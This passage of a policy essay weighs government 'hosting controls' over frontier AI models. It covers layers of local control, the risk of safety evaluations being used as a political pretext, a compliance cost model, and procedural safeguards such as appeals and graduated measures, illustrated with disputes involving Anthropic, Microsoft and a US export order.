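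| What local people control | Example | What a foreign government can still do | Use for an evaluation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A foreign company's ordinary cloud region | Order the owner to close accounts or hand over data | Inspectors can enter the building |
| Ownership | France's SecNumCloud standard, which limits non-European shareholdings | Stop supplies of foreign software and chips | The owner has no foreign parent to obey |
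| Staff | AWS European Sovereign Cloud, with staff living in the EU | Put pressure on the American parent | Local staff can carry out a suspension |
| Software | The openDesk package that the criminal court chose | Stop supplies of foreign chips | The operator can add its own monitoring |
| Chips | Huawei's AI chips in China | Restrict the machines that make chips | The host can keep supplying data centres it approves |

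Local hosting alone gives weak protection against foreign orders. In June 2025 a senior manager of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. Local ownership does not give full protection either. The cloud provider Bleu belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini but runs Microsoft's software. If Microsoft had to stop supplying it, Bleu could probably keep operating for a while, but its systems would become less safe without security updates.

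An evaluation rule does not require control over all five. A host mainly needs access to the building and a local operator who will obey a suspension order. Controlling the chips as well would cost far more, and few countries could do it. It would protect a country from a supplier's government but would not help it find out whether a model is dangerous.

More local control can also make abuse easier. If a host government ordered a foreign cloud company to shut down a critic's chatbot, the company might refuse, or ask its own government for help. A provider that the host government controlled would be less likely to do either.

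### Safety as a pretext

The most serious objection to hosting controls is that a government could use them for purposes other than safety. It could fail a chatbot for criticising the president, delay a foreign developer's test until that developer's government lowered a tariff, or give a friendly company a quick and easy test. Often a private threat would be enough, so there would be no order for a court to review.

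The Anthropic dispute makes this hard to dismiss, because a federal judge found that the government had used national security as a reason to punish a critic. The motives behind the June order are less clear. Jassy had said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, but the order named only Anthropic's. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department whether it had evaluated every model against the same standard. There may have been an innocent reason for naming only Anthropic's models, since Fable 5 had just come out and Amazon had found a specific flaw in it.

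According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary testing route. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A voluntary system backed by this kind of threat may get models tested, but it also lets officials ask for things that no law requires.

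Supporters of hosting controls can reply that the US government did all this without a hosting law. It used its powers over purchasing and exports, which it would still have if Congress never passed a law on data centres. I find this persuasive only if a new law limits how officials use those older powers, because otherwise it gives them another power.

Fear of abuse also reduces a government's leverage. Let a be the chance of an arbitrary cut-off and L the loss it would cause. If the alternative country has no such risk, the developer complies when

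c + a × L ≤ r + m

where c is the cost of the evaluation, r the extra cost of running elsewhere and m the local business at stake, as before. Suppose c is $20 million, r is $5 million and m is $20 million. Without any fear of abuse, complying costs $5 million less than leaving. If the developer sees a 10 per cent chance of losing $80 million, staying costs $28 million and it leaves. If a quick appeal would reduce the loss to $20 million, staying costs $22 million and the developer complies again. Legal protections for developers can therefore make a hosting condition more effective.

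### Which protections would have helped

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The table compares three of the cases with the protections such a process might include.

| Protection | Microsoft and the Israeli unit | Pentagon and Anthropic | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Ban on mass surveillance | Narrow in one law, broad in the other | Broad national-security grounds |
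| Independent evaluator | Outside law firm | None on record | None made public |
| Written reasons | Message to staff | Memorandum disclosed after Anthropic sued | Letter without technical details |
| Appeal | None mentioned | Two court cases with opposite results | Customer's lawsuit, later dropped |
| Lesser measures | Only some services disabled | No analysis of alternatives on record | Limited access after two weeks |

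**Narrow purposes.** In the Pentagon case, the narrower law protected Anthropic but the broader one did not. The appeals court also resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A hosting law should therefore name the dangers it covers, such as help with biological weapons, and forbid excluding a developer for its opinions. But careful wording helps little if officials can use a broader law for the same purpose.

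An independent evaluator could have tested Fable 5 alongside its competitors and reported whether the flaw gave users anything they could not get elsewhere. When members of Congress asked Kessler who had assessed the risk, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department that issued the order. An evaluator outside that department would have been more convincing. But it could not have settled the Pentagon's complaint, because testing a model cannot show whether officials should trust the company's managers.

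A government can satisfy a requirement to give written reasons with a standard sentence. Both laws required Hegseth to certify that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available, and he did, but Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the department had considered. A better rule would make officials list the alternatives and explain why each would fail. If the reasons were classified, a judge and a security-cleared lawyer for the developer could still read them.

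Anthropic got its first injunction within a month, but the appeal over the second law took much longer. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the supply-chain risk designation under that law, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed around 1 September, more than three weeks before the court ruled on the appeal. Foreign developers may be worse off, since many lack constitutional rights in the United States. A hosting law would have to explicitly give a company like Moonshot a right of appeal.

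Emergency orders could expire after 14 days unless a judge extended them. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June order before a judge by 26 June. Suspending every order until the appeal is over would be too risky, because a dangerous model could keep running for months.

**Graduated measures.** A regulator could start by demanding information and a fix, then limit the model to vetted customers, then stop new customers, and shut the model down only if these steps failed. Microsoft was at least selective in its decision about the Israeli unit, disabling some services but continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel. Commerce worked in the opposite order. It first imposed a restriction that took the models away from everyone, then allowed vetted customers two weeks later. During an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face, going step by step would be a mistake,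 and the regulator should be able to stop the model first and justify the decision to a judge afterwards.
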